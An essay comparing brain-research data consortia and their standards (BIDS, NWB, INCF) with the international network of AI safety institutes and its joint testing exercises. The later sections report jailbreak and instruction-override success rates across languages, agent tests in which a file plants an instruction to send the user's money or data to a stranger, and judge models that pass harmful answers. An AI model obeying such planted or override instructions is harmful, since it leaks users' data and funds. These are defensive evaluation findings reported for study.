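# What international brain data consortia can teach shared AI safety infrastructure

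## The brain research consortia and the network of AI safety institutes

Brain initiatives are large, publicly funded national or regional programmes of brain research. The European Union, the United States and Japan started theirs in 2013 and 2014, and Australia, South Korea and China followed. Much of their work depends on data consortia, which are groups of institutions that agree to collect, store or analyse data under common rules. Scientists in these consortia have spent more than a decade trying to move brain data across borders, with mixed results.

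Governments have since begun something similar for artificial intelligence. An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Since November 2024, an international network has linked the institutes of ten members so they can compare testing methods. Officials and researchers also discuss adding shared test sets, shared data on the inner workings of AI models, and stronger international bodies.

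In both brain research and AI safety, separate national bodies want results that hold across borders, but each answers to its own government and works under its own laws and budget. Using the history of brain research to predict what will happen in AI is an argument by analogy, and it holds only where the same mechanism operates in both fields.

### Why brain research became multinational

A laboratory usually studies the brain at one level: molecules, single cells, local circuits or the whole organ. Diseases and mental functions involve several levels at once, and brains differ from person to person at every level, so a result from a few brains at one level is rarely conclusive. *The coming decade of digital brain research* (Amunts, Axer and colleagues, 2024) adds that ethical and practical limits prevent researchers from obtaining all the data they need directly from human material. The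 most useful recordings have fine resolution in space and time, broad coverage and strict quality control. They are scarce and usually come from many laboratories.

*International Data Governance for Neuroscience* (Eke, Bernard and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2022) attributes the growth of data sharing partly to the need for datasets larger than any single laboratory could collect, and partly to scientists' demand for reproducible findings. A typical brain-imaging protocol yields nearly 50 gigabytes per participant per visit, so 20,000 visits produce about a petabyte. Large studies that follow people over many years approach that size.

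For some diseases, a single country also has too few patients. About 2.8 million people worldwide, or 35.9 in every 100,000, have multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord (Peeters, 2024, *The arisal of data spaces*). At that average rate, a country of ten million has about 3,600 patients, and far fewer who are children or in the earliest stage of the disease. National registries from the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Italy and Sweden have therefore joined an international registry in a network that covers more than 250,000 patients. Peeters notes that even this number falls considerably once a study applies its inclusion criteria.

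Research aims and methods vary so much between laboratories that scientists often cannot compare the data directly, Amunts and colleagues write. If a hundred laboratories each scan fifty people in their own way, the results do not amount to one study of five thousand people. Pooling data requires comparable measurement, which means that laboratories measure in ways similar enough for differences in results to reflect the thing measured and not the method.

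### The brain initiatives and the bodies that connect them

The Human Brain Project, the European Union's brain initiative, ran from 2013 to September 2023. The European Commission counted 155 participating organisations from 19 countries. The project's cost is usually given as €607 million, which includes contributions from the partners, according to a note in its *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023). The EU itself paid €406 million, and the total fell well short of the €1 billion originally promised, as reported in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (August 2023).

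Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Human Brain Project, said it would be able to simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade. It did not achieve this, and Markram lost control of the project because of an early revolt over its management. Its lasting products are an atlas of about 200 brain regions and EBRAINS, an online platform that offers data and simulation tools to scientists anywhere. One clinical trial connected with the platform recruited 356 people across 11 French hospitals to test whether a computer model of a patient's brain can help surgeons find the origin of epileptic seizures.

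Opinions of the project as a whole differ. According to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, a panel of independent experts reached a strongly positive conclusion in a ten-year assessment that the Commission released, but EBRAINS, as the project's successor, has an interest in the verdict. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who was a member of the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

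The US BRAIN (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) Initiative began in 2013. It focuses on tools to catalogue, monitor and measure the brain. Its director, John Ngai of the National Institutes of Health, has defended collecting data as a proper aim for big science when the steps towards larger goals are uncertain. According to Scientific American in 2023, the programme was expected to continue until 2026.

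Japan's Brain/MINDS started in 2014 and is best known for mapping the brain of the marmoset, a small monkey. The project's leaders hoped it would run for 15 years in total. The China Brain Project, the youngest of the large initiatives, began in 2021. It combines basic research on cognition with work on brain disease and brain-inspired computing.

Two other bodies connect these programmes but run no laboratories of their own. The International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility (INCF) began in 2005, well before the large initiatives, and grew out of a proposal at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It works on technical standards, and Eke and colleagues credit it with a key role in developing and harmonising them for neuroscientists worldwide.

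The International Brain Initiative is a later and looser collective of national and regional programmes. It coordinates its members through working groups but does not own their data, which sit in separate archives, such as EBRAINS, in different countries. In a paper for one of these working groups, Eke and colleagues collected the members' data-sharing policies. They had difficulty because each programme had written its policy for a national readership, sometimes in a language that outsiders could not understand.

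### AI safety institutes and what they test

The American AI safety institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the secretary of commerce, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. NIST's official page on its duties now has the title *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is the institute's present name. The new name fits a wider change in federal vocabulary. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

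The institute makes voluntary agreements with AI companies and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for back doors and other hidden behaviour. In April 2026 it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute must help NIST staff "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", which gives it a stake in whose methods the network's other members adopt, regardless of which work best.

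An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The evaluator decides what the test should measure and chooses a test set, which consists of questions or tasks and their scoring rules. The evaluator then prompts and equips the model so that the test shows what it can do. This step is called elicitation, and it matters because a model without the right tools or instructions may fail a task it could otherwise complete. Finally, the evaluator runs the model, records the settings, scores the answers and reports the result.

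In the Network's first joint testing exercise, in 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, multilingual ability and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model asked to answer from a given text adds things the text does not contain. The founding fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, lists among the lessons that small differences in method can affect the results. Brain scientists have the same problem, and this is the clearest sign so far that it also occurs in AI testing.

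Researchers evaluate a model from outside, but in interpretability research they study the weights and activations inside it. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and inspect it. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing an input. An interpretability dataset consists of stored activations, or of features and labels that researchers have derived from them.

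Suppose a laboratory feeds ten thousand sentences into a model, half true and half false, and saves the activations from one stage of the computation, each labeled "true" or "false". A second laboratory can then search the file for a pattern that separates the two groups without running the model. Anyone who has the model's weights and the sentences can also recreate the file, whereas no laboratory can repeat a brain recording exactly.

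### The Network from 2024 to 2026

Gina Raimondo, then US secretary of commerce, announced the network of institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany were among the signatories of its founding document, a statement of intent from that summit, and were at first potential members. In September the US government confirmed Kenya as the last initial member instead, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

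The network of AI safety institutes held its founding meeting in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024. Its ten members were the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. France takes part both directly and through the EU. The membership was the same in July 2026. China, which has a large brain initiative and some of the strongest AI developers, is not a member.

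The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations in its mission statement. The members agreed on four areas of work: research on AI safety, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. The United States was the first chair. At the launch, government agencies in the United States, Australia and Korea and several philanthropies promised a total of more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. Each committed its own money, with no common fund, whereas the Human Brain Project had distributed a large central grant to its laboratories.

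In December 2025 the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. They dropped "safety" from their title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The UK became coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 the members published eight areas of agreement on evaluation and five open questions. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), sets them out.

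Britain and the United States described the Network's purpose differently. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called trust the foundation of progress and the Network's mission. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that American participation is aimed at practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members can work together on test methods under either description. Joint control of data or findings would probably be harder, because members would have to agree on what the material is for and who may see it. This is an inference from the two statements, and a common store of sensitive results open on equal terms to all ten members would be evidence against it.

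The members had planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit. In July 2026, twenty months after the founding meeting, they met in Seoul during the International Conference on Machine Learning and completed their first best practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). NAAIMES is the Network's new abbreviation. The document advises outside evaluators on how to run tests that others can compare. The members plan to work next on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

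The Network appears to have issued no further joint guidance by early December 2026, but individual institutes have been more active. The American institute is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to measure the extra ability that people gain from AI. NIST also lists a recent joint study by the American and British institutes. Two members with large technical staffs can evidently work together faster than ten members can.

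### Data governance, FAIR and four recurring issues

Partners who agree on how to measure must still decide who may hold, use or share the results. These decisions are part of data governance, the principles, policies and procedures that set out how data may be collected, stored, shared, used and deleted. Eke and colleagues distinguish it from data management. For example, backing up a brain scan is data management, while deciding whether a company in another country may use the scan is data governance.

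Their paper explains that without common rules across borders, responsibility for sharing data falls on individual researchers and their institutions. An institution that fears liability may read a general regulation so strictly that it blocks sharing the law would have allowed. They searched a wide range of biomedical fields for an established international framework to copy and found none, though genetics had produced some useful tools. Neuroscience had by then built archives and made great progress on technical standards, but the rules for sharing had lagged behind.

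FAIR is the best-known set of goals for data sharing. It stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Findable data have a catalogue entry and a lasting identifier. Accessible data have a known procedure for obtaining them, which may involve an application that can be refused, so FAIR data need not be open to everyone. Interoperable data use formats and terms that other people's software can read. Reusable data have a clear enough licence and enough description for an outsider to work with them.

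This aim only partly suits AI test sets. If a test set circulates freely, it may end up in the next model's training data and make that model's score misleading, a problem called contamination. Brain scans don't have this problem because they keep their value when others read them. Given this difference, AI safety institutes will probably share formats and scoring methods more readily than test questions. If they regularly published complete, current test sets for dangerous capabilities, that would be evidence against this prediction.

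The brain consortia have repeatedly faced problems with standards, data sovereignty, consent and funding. Laboratories name, arrange and describe their data in different ways, and somebody has to persuade them to change. Data sovereignty, the claim of a state or community to decide what happens to data from its people or territory, can prevent a dataset from leaving a country even when its format is perfect. Participants consent to a particular study, but researchers elsewhere may later want the data for purposes nobody had foreseen. Funding is unequal and short-lived, so some partners can barely take part and an archive may outlast the grant that built it.

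## Data standards in brain research

A data standard is an agreed way of naming, arranging and describing data so that other people's software can read it. Before brain imaging had a common standard, archives needed staff to arrange the data. OpenfMRI, a public archive at Stanford University, collected functional MRI scans, which follow brain activity through changes in blood flow. A curator worked with each depositor to rearrange the files, and the only test of the result was whether the archive's analysis software would run on it. *The past, present, and future of the brain imaging data structure (BIDS)* (Poldrack, Markiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that this required a lot of staff time and greatly limited how much data the archive could accept. OpenfMRI held 24 datasets in 2014, according to *The past, present and future of neuroscience data sharing* (Martone, 2024).

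### The Brain Imaging Data Structure

Russell Poldrack, whose group ran OpenfMRI, and his Stanford colleague Chris Gorgolewski wanted a new archive in which laboratories would prepare their own data and software would check it. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American charity, gave them a substantial grant. They and other researchers sketched a standard, the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), at a meeting at Stanford in January 2015, with support from INCF, and released a draft with 22 example datasets that September. Gorgolewski, Auer and colleagues published the first official version in *The brain imaging data structure* (2016).

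One of their examples is a study of 29 people at the University of California, Los Angeles. Under BIDS, the first participant's files look like this, with only one of the study's four tasks shown:

```
dataset_description.json
participants.tsv
sub-01/
    anat/
        sub-01_T1w.nii.gz
        sub-01_T1w.json
        sub-01_inplaneT2.nii.gz
        sub-01_inplaneT2.json
    dwi/
        sub-01_dwi.nii.gz
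        sub-01_dwi.json
        sub-01_dwi.bval
        sub-01_dwi.bvec
    func/
        sub-01_task-stopsignal_bold.nii.gz
        sub-01_task-stopsignal_bold.json
        sub-01_task-stopsignal_events.tsv
```

The "anat" folder holds anatomical scans, "dwi" holds diffusion scans, which follow the movement of water through brain tissue, and "func" holds scans made during a task. Each file name consists of key-value pairs, such as "sub-01" (participant 1) and "task-stopsignal", followed by the type of data. The researcher chooses the values, but the keys and data types come from a fixed list, so a program can identify a file's contents from its name alone.

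Files ending in ".nii.gz" are images in NIfTI, a format that nearly all major MRI software can read. Each image has a description file with the same name and the ending ".json", which lists the scanner settings in plain text, including the repetition time, the interval between successive images of the brain. The "events" table gives the start and length of every stimulus or response, and the "bval" and "bvec" files give the settings of the diffusion scan. At the top level, one file names the dataset and the version of BIDS, and another lists the participants with details such as age and sex. If all scans share a setting, the researcher can write it once at the top level, and it applies to every scan unless a file lower down gives a different value.

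A free program, the BIDS Validator, checks the finished folder. A missing required item, such as the repetition time of a functional scan, produces an error, and a missing recommended item produces a warning. The program also looks for common mistakes, such as times in milliseconds instead of seconds, missing scans, and settings that vary between participants. It runs in a web browser and uploads nothing, so laboratories can use it on confidential data. Gorgolewski and colleagues kept the list of required items short so that more laboratories would adopt the standard.

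OpenNeuro, the archive that replaced OpenfMRI, takes data in BIDS format. It had 1,076 public datasets in June 2024, according to *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem* (Iyer et al., 2024). Poldrack and colleagues estimate that researchers have converted well over 100,000 datasets to BIDS. They extrapolate from the reports that a quality-control program sends for each scan it processes, unless the user opts out.

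### Neurodata Without Borders

Scientists who record from individual neurons use more varied equipment than those who scan whole brains, and much of it is home-made. A consortium of research organisations founded Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) in 2014 to create a standard for these recordings. The first version was too narrow and lacked dependable software. *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science* (Rübel, Tritt and colleagues, 2022) describes it as "hard to use and unreliable in practice". The team redesigned the standard and released version 2.0 in January 2019. The Kavli Foundation had paid for most of the prototype, and the US BRAIN Initiative then became the main funder.

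An NWB file can hold all the measurements from one experiment and the information needed to understand them. Suppose a mouse looks at pictures while electrodes record from its neurons and a microscope films the same tissue. The file can contain the raw voltages, the microscope images, the pictures, the animal's movements, and the times when each neuron fired, which software calculates from the voltages. These streams start at different times and run at different rates, but the file places them all on one clock, so an analyst can see what a neuron did just after a picture appeared. Some descriptions are compulsory, such as the table of electrode locations and characteristics that a voltage recording must refer to.

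A laboratory with a new kind of measurement can write an extension, which is a formal definition of a new data type that usually builds on an existing one. For example, an extension for computer simulations of neurons takes NWB's general type for anything measured over time and adds a record of which part of which cell each value belongs to. NWB's standard software can read and write the extended files, and a public catalogue lists the extensions for others to use. If an extension becomes popular, its owners can propose it for the core standard. NWB's technical team reviews the proposal first, followed by a working group of likely users and then the wider community.

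Neurodata Without Borders' *Supporting NWB* reports more than 400 open datasets, totaling over 398 terabytes, on DANDI, the BRAIN Initiative's archive for neurophysiology recordings. The team also counts 231 publications that reused the data and more than two petabytes of downloads. But Ashley Juavinett, a neurobiologist who wrote a textbook on working with these datasets, told The Transmitter in *Neurophysiology data-sharing system faces funding cliff* that much of the early effort went into getting data into the NWB format, and that uptake in its use has "not quite been realized yet".

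The two accounts are compatible. The 231 publications are evidence of reuse, but a few well-known datasets could account for most of them, and the total doesn't show how many of the 400 datasets no outsider has analysed. Downloads amount to about five times the size of the collection, but a handful of groups copying the largest datasets could produce that volume. In 2025 the Kavli Foundation awarded grants specifically for reanalysing open data (*Kavli Announces 2025 NeuroData Discovery Grant Recipients*), so at least one funder thought reuse needed dedicated funding.

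A well-formatted file may still lack information the next researcher needs. *HED LANG*, a paper on describing language experiments, gives the example of a scientist who wants datasets that include both nouns and verbs. BIDS files give the time of each event, but the scientist also needs to know which words the participants heard or read. Martone likewise reports that public neuroscience data are still often hard to find and use.

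### How INCF reviews standards

For about ten years INCF developed standards itself through expert task forces. This was expensive, often too slow to keep up with new technology, and gave the wider community no formal way to comment. In 2018 INCF began to evaluate standards made by others, as Abrams, Bjaalie and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Standards Organization for Open and FAIR Neuroscience*. Its reviewers consider seven areas:

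- openness, including a licence that lets anyone use the standard
- support for FAIR data
- tested and documented software
- clear rules for making decisions
- use beyond the group that made the standard, including in other countries
- plans for long-term maintenance
- comparison with similar standards

Anyone can submit a standard to INCF for endorsement. The standard's maintainers answer a questionnaire, and two expert reviewers assess the answers. The committee then publishes a report and invites comments for 60 days before deciding whether the standard has enough support. It reviews endorsed standards every two years. INCF's *Endorse* lists 19 submissions and 12 endorsements, which include best practices as well as technical standards. BIDS was the first endorsed, in November 2018, and NWB followed in April 2020. Later that year the committee judged NIDM-Results, a format for the results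 of imaging analyses, not ready for endorsement.

INCF intended to endorse only one standard in each area unless two were complementary. Its reviewers found that NWB overlapped with NIX, a more general format for annotated scientific data, and with the part of BIDS that covers electrical recordings from the scalp. INCF endorsed all three and recommended that their developers work together on exchanging data. INCF's review process therefore seems better at screening out unfinished standards than at choosing between finished ones.

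Abrams and colleagues considered it too early to measure the effect of endorsement on adoption. The effect will be hard to isolate, because INCF endorses only standards that already have proven users.

### A common format and comparable measurement

Datasets from two laboratories can both pass the BIDS Validator even if the laboratories measured different things. For example, one may have asked participants to answer quickly and the other to answer accurately. BIDS has an optional field for such instructions, but recording them does not make the measurements comparable. The laboratories also have to agree on how they run the experiment.

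Even standardised methods may not produce consistent results across laboratories. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek tested six behaviours in mice of the same strains at three laboratories and tried to standardise the equipment, procedures and care. Results still differed clearly between sites on several tests, including how far mice travelled in an open space, according to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*.

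The International Brain Laboratory (IBL), a collaboration that studies how mice make decisions, tried again with tighter control. A mouse with its head held in place saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre, receiving sugar water for correct answers. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021) reports on 206 mice that started training in seven laboratories across three countries. The laboratories used the same equipment, software and training steps, and the same rules for the animals' strain, age, weight and food. They recorded temperature, humidity, noise and light cycles but did not try to equalise them.

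The 140 mice that learned the basic task took between 3 and 59 days, and the average time differed significantly between laboratories. *How to Control Behavioral Studies for Rodents* suggests that differences in how people handled the animals contributed. Once the mice had learned the task, their behaviour did not differ significantly between laboratories.

Part of this agreement follows from the design, because a mouse counted as trained only after meeting fixed performance targets in three consecutive sessions. But the laboratories also had similar results on how much a mouse relied on its past successes and failures, which the targets did not cover.

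The IBL then recorded brain activity during the task. Experimenters in ten laboratories made 121 recordings with Neuropixels probes, thin mass-produced devices with 384 recording channels each, all aimed at the same location. *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probes entered the brain an average of 0.36 millimetres from the planned point. Experimenters had moved some probes to avoid blood vessels, but this explained only part of the error. A more likely main cause is that landmarks on the skull do not line up exactly with the brain beneath. No laboratory was systematically worse than the others.

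The researchers then excluded poor recordings with a common set of quality rules. They defined a result as reproducible if an analyst could not tell from the data which laboratory had produced it. The number of neurons detected and their firing rates met this test. The proportion of neurons that responded to the pattern or to the mouse's choice sometimes did not, depending on the brain region. Neuroscientists routinely report such proportions, which are among the results that matter most to them. Banga and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the placement of the probes and partly to the low statistical power of tests on single neurons. Tests that used a neuron's whole pattern of response were more reliable.

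Results can also disagree because of how the data were analyzed. Different programs find different neurons in the same voltage recordings, so the IBL researchers had to reprocess their own recordings and those of two other projects with the same software to compare them.

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same functional MRI scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about activity in specific brain regions, and no two teams chose the same sequence of analysis steps. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, which is substantial given that an even split would be 50%. Some teams reached different conclusions even though their intermediate maps of brain activity were very similar. Because all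 the teams had the same data, differences in file format or scanning method cannot explain their disagreement.

Between 2016 and 2022, members of the BIDS community developed a standard way to describe the statistical model used in an analysis. Readers can use it to see exactly where two analyses differ, but researchers still choose which model to use.

### Do standards freeze a changing field?

A common objection is that a standard preserves the methods in use when it was written. Once archives and software depend on it, it is hard to change. The first version of BIDS covered only MRI and related behavioural and bodily recordings. It left out electrical and magnetic recordings of brain activity because they had no widely accepted file format.

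Defenders of BIDS point to its extension process, in which anyone can propose an extension and volunteers then draft it in a public document. Researchers who use magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, held their first meeting about an extension in October 2016. They surveyed their colleagues in 2017, and the extension became part of BIDS in April 2018. By December 2023 the community had added eleven extensions, including ones for electrical recordings, PET scans and microscopy.

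Standards for processed data took longer to develop. Discussion began in 2017, but the first common principles appeared only in June 2020, partly because researchers can process a scan in an almost unlimited number of ways. Some other proposals have stalled when their developers had no time to work on them.

Extensions help a standard grow, but its core remains harder to change. In BIDS, the rule that lets a setting apply to all the files below it saves repetition but complicates the software. Changing the rule would break existing tools, so the community has been discussing a change as part of a possible BIDS 2.0. The folder structure also suits raw scans of individual participants better than results that combine several types of scan. The objection therefore applies to the foundations of BIDS, but mostly not to its coverage.

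NWB gives laboratories more freedom, since they can use an extension before anyone has approved it, but other people's analysis tools may not be able to process the new data type. Keeping the core up to date also takes paid staff, and the main grant for that work was due to end in February 2026.

*NDI* (García Murillo, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposes standardising the software interface instead of the files. Laboratories could then keep their own formats, though somebody would still have to write and maintain a connection to each format.

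### When standards spread, and when results become comparable

XCEDE, an earlier standard for clinical and imaging data, never became popular. Gorgolewski and colleagues suspect this was because its description files were hard to write without training in informatics, it did not specify an image format, and few analysis programs supported it. BIDS relied on simple text files and an image format that most laboratories already used. Its developers also helped create programs that run on any BIDS dataset, so a laboratory benefited from converting its data even if it never shared them. They dropped "Open" from the original name, Open Brain Imaging Data Structure, to make clear that laboratories could benefit without sharing data.

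BIDS also had little competition, because most laboratories had arranged their files in their own way. In genetics, by contrast, Abrams and colleagues cite a register of 38 standards for gene-expression data, only one of which had publications, a maintainer and evidence of use. The leaders of BIDS were also willing to refuse requests. They rejected MINC, a rival image format they considered technically superior, because supporting two formats would have made every tool harder to write.

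Apart from OpenNeuro, no large database or consortium adopted BIDS in its early years. Poldrack and colleagues explain that such projects want to solve their problems quickly, while a community standard needs time for consultation. They recommend that funders require large projects to use community standards.

Funders already have some influence. Since 2019 the BRAIN Initiative has directed its grant holders to deposit their data in one of its archives, several of which accept BIDS or NWB. This makes it hard to tell how much of the recent growth is voluntary. Poldrack and colleagues, who are describing the success of a standard they developed, also warn that luck played a part.

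Comparable results required stricter conditions. The IBL laboratories shared equipment, procedures, quality rules and analysis software, and sent their data through one central pipeline. According to the International Brain Initiative's *Strengthening Data Sharing in Neuroscience*, IBL neuroscientist Kenneth Harris told a 2021 symposium that software that worked 99% of the time was not good enough, and that the team's engineers had spent an enormous amount of time raising this to 99.9%. Even then, the results agreed only where the measurement could tolerate small errors in placing the probe. The 70-team study suggests that researchers who want comparable conclusions should also agree on the analysis before they see the results.

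These conditions help explain why common formats have spread much further than common methods. A laboratory can convert its files to BIDS without changing how it runs an experiment. The IBL's members had to give up many of their own choices, but they had reason to because they had joined to study one question together.

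## Standards for AI evaluations shared between governments

Members of the Network have tried to make their measurements comparable through joint testing exercises, in which several institutes test the same models and compare methods and results. They published three, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and appear not to have published a fourth by early December 2026. For each exercise, the institutes had to decide what to ask a model, how to ask it and how to grade the answers.

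### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on two public test sets. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems. SQuAD2.0, used to test for hallucination, contains passages with questions, some of which the passages do not answer. The institutes knew both tests were probably too easy for leading models, but they mainly wanted to learn how to test together.

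For GSM8K, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning before it answered. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Staff exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. The institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's output, and their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. If the limit cuts the reasoning short, or the program extracts the wrong number, a correct solution can count as an error.

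For SQuAD2.0, the institutes wrote different prompts on purpose to see how much the prompt mattered.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before the fix) | 77.5 | four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | no examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | no examples, written reasoning, detailed instructions |

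The F1 score combines precision and recall, so a model loses points for adding wrong material and for leaving out right material. The American score is 9.4 points higher than the British one, and neither is a mistake. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt, while the British team tested the model with plain instructions. An official who saw only one of the two scores would be misled about how well the institutes agreed.

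The American institute ran a third test set, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompt were always in English, which may account for part of the gap. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Ten languages, many graders

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its multilingual half. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from three public test sets, and Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, and others tried to trick the model into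 ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking). Native speakers then judged whether each answer was acceptable.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The paper does not identify which model is which. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest.

Translating a prompt can change what it tests. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used "menyalin", a neutral word for copying. Canadian annotators, who graded the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described an offence, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

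Annotators also judged similar answers differently. When asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, a model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the English annotator considered the answer too vague to act on. Still, over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the model wrote.

The institutes also had a third model grade the answers, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu answers, the two highest rates. The Japanese institute examined 400 answers from one model. Its annotators found 81 of them unacceptable, but the judge model passed 40 of those. The judge never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. Errors in this direction make a model look safer than it is, and a larger sample does not remove the bias. Across the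 exercise, the most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese with the same settings but on slightly different computer set-ups. In Japan's run, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. In Singapore's run, Japanese was also among the languages in which models resisted such attacks least, with about half the answers acceptable for at least one model. The direction is therefore the same in both runs, but the figures are harder to compare because people graded the joint results, while Japan scored its own run automatically.

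In the other half of the exercise, the United Kingdom tested Mistral Large on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on the prompts before they began and used one software framework. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that review went faster than in the pilot because staff did not have to reconcile different set-ups afterwards.

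### Agents

The members' third exercise tested AI agents. They published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States, although the cybersecurity tests used the US institute's version of one test set.

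Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to do something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contains an instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The agent passes if the harmful instruction fails. All the tools were simulated, so no money could move. The larger model, Model A, passed about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller Model B about 23%. Both rates were lower than in the February exercise, though the tasks and models were different.

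UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two models used as judges disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another. For the 25 harmless tasks in English, Japan's part of the report gives Model B a pass rate of 28% (seven passes), while Australia's gives 12% (three passes). Japan warns that its model letters may not match those in the main report, but both parts probably describe the same model, because their other English results for Model B are close.

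Both institutes were checking Singapore's English results, so the gap probably comes from people reading the same transcripts differently. Seah and colleagues report that some annotators forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily marked a case "not applicable", for example after a technical failure. Model B had many technical failures on these tasks.

The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They gave two open models, E and F, tasks in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a file or program. All three participants started with the same settings and ten attempts per task, then varied one setting at a time.

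The choice of test set mattered more than any setting. In one comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on the harder Cybench. Doubling the amount of text the models could process produced almost no additional successes. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. The summary of findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's public account repeats the error. The models also differed in two related settings that limit unlikely words, which may explain this difference. Either way, giving two models the same temperature does not guarantee a fair comparison.

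Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions told the agent to use "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Most affected tasks could still be solved, but the published success rates may be too low.

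### The best practice document, step by step

Many of these problems reappear in the July 2026 best practice document from NAAIMES, which covers existing tests with automatic grading, such as one an outside evaluator might use to measure how well a model answers graduate-level science questions.

The evaluator defines the objective by writing down why the test is necessary and exactly what it should measure. Someone comparing two models for purchase needs different evidence from someone assessing a security risk. A term like "graduate-level science" also needs a definition that states which subjects count and whether the score measures knowledge alone or predicts useful work in a laboratory. If the skill has several parts, the evaluator measures them separately.

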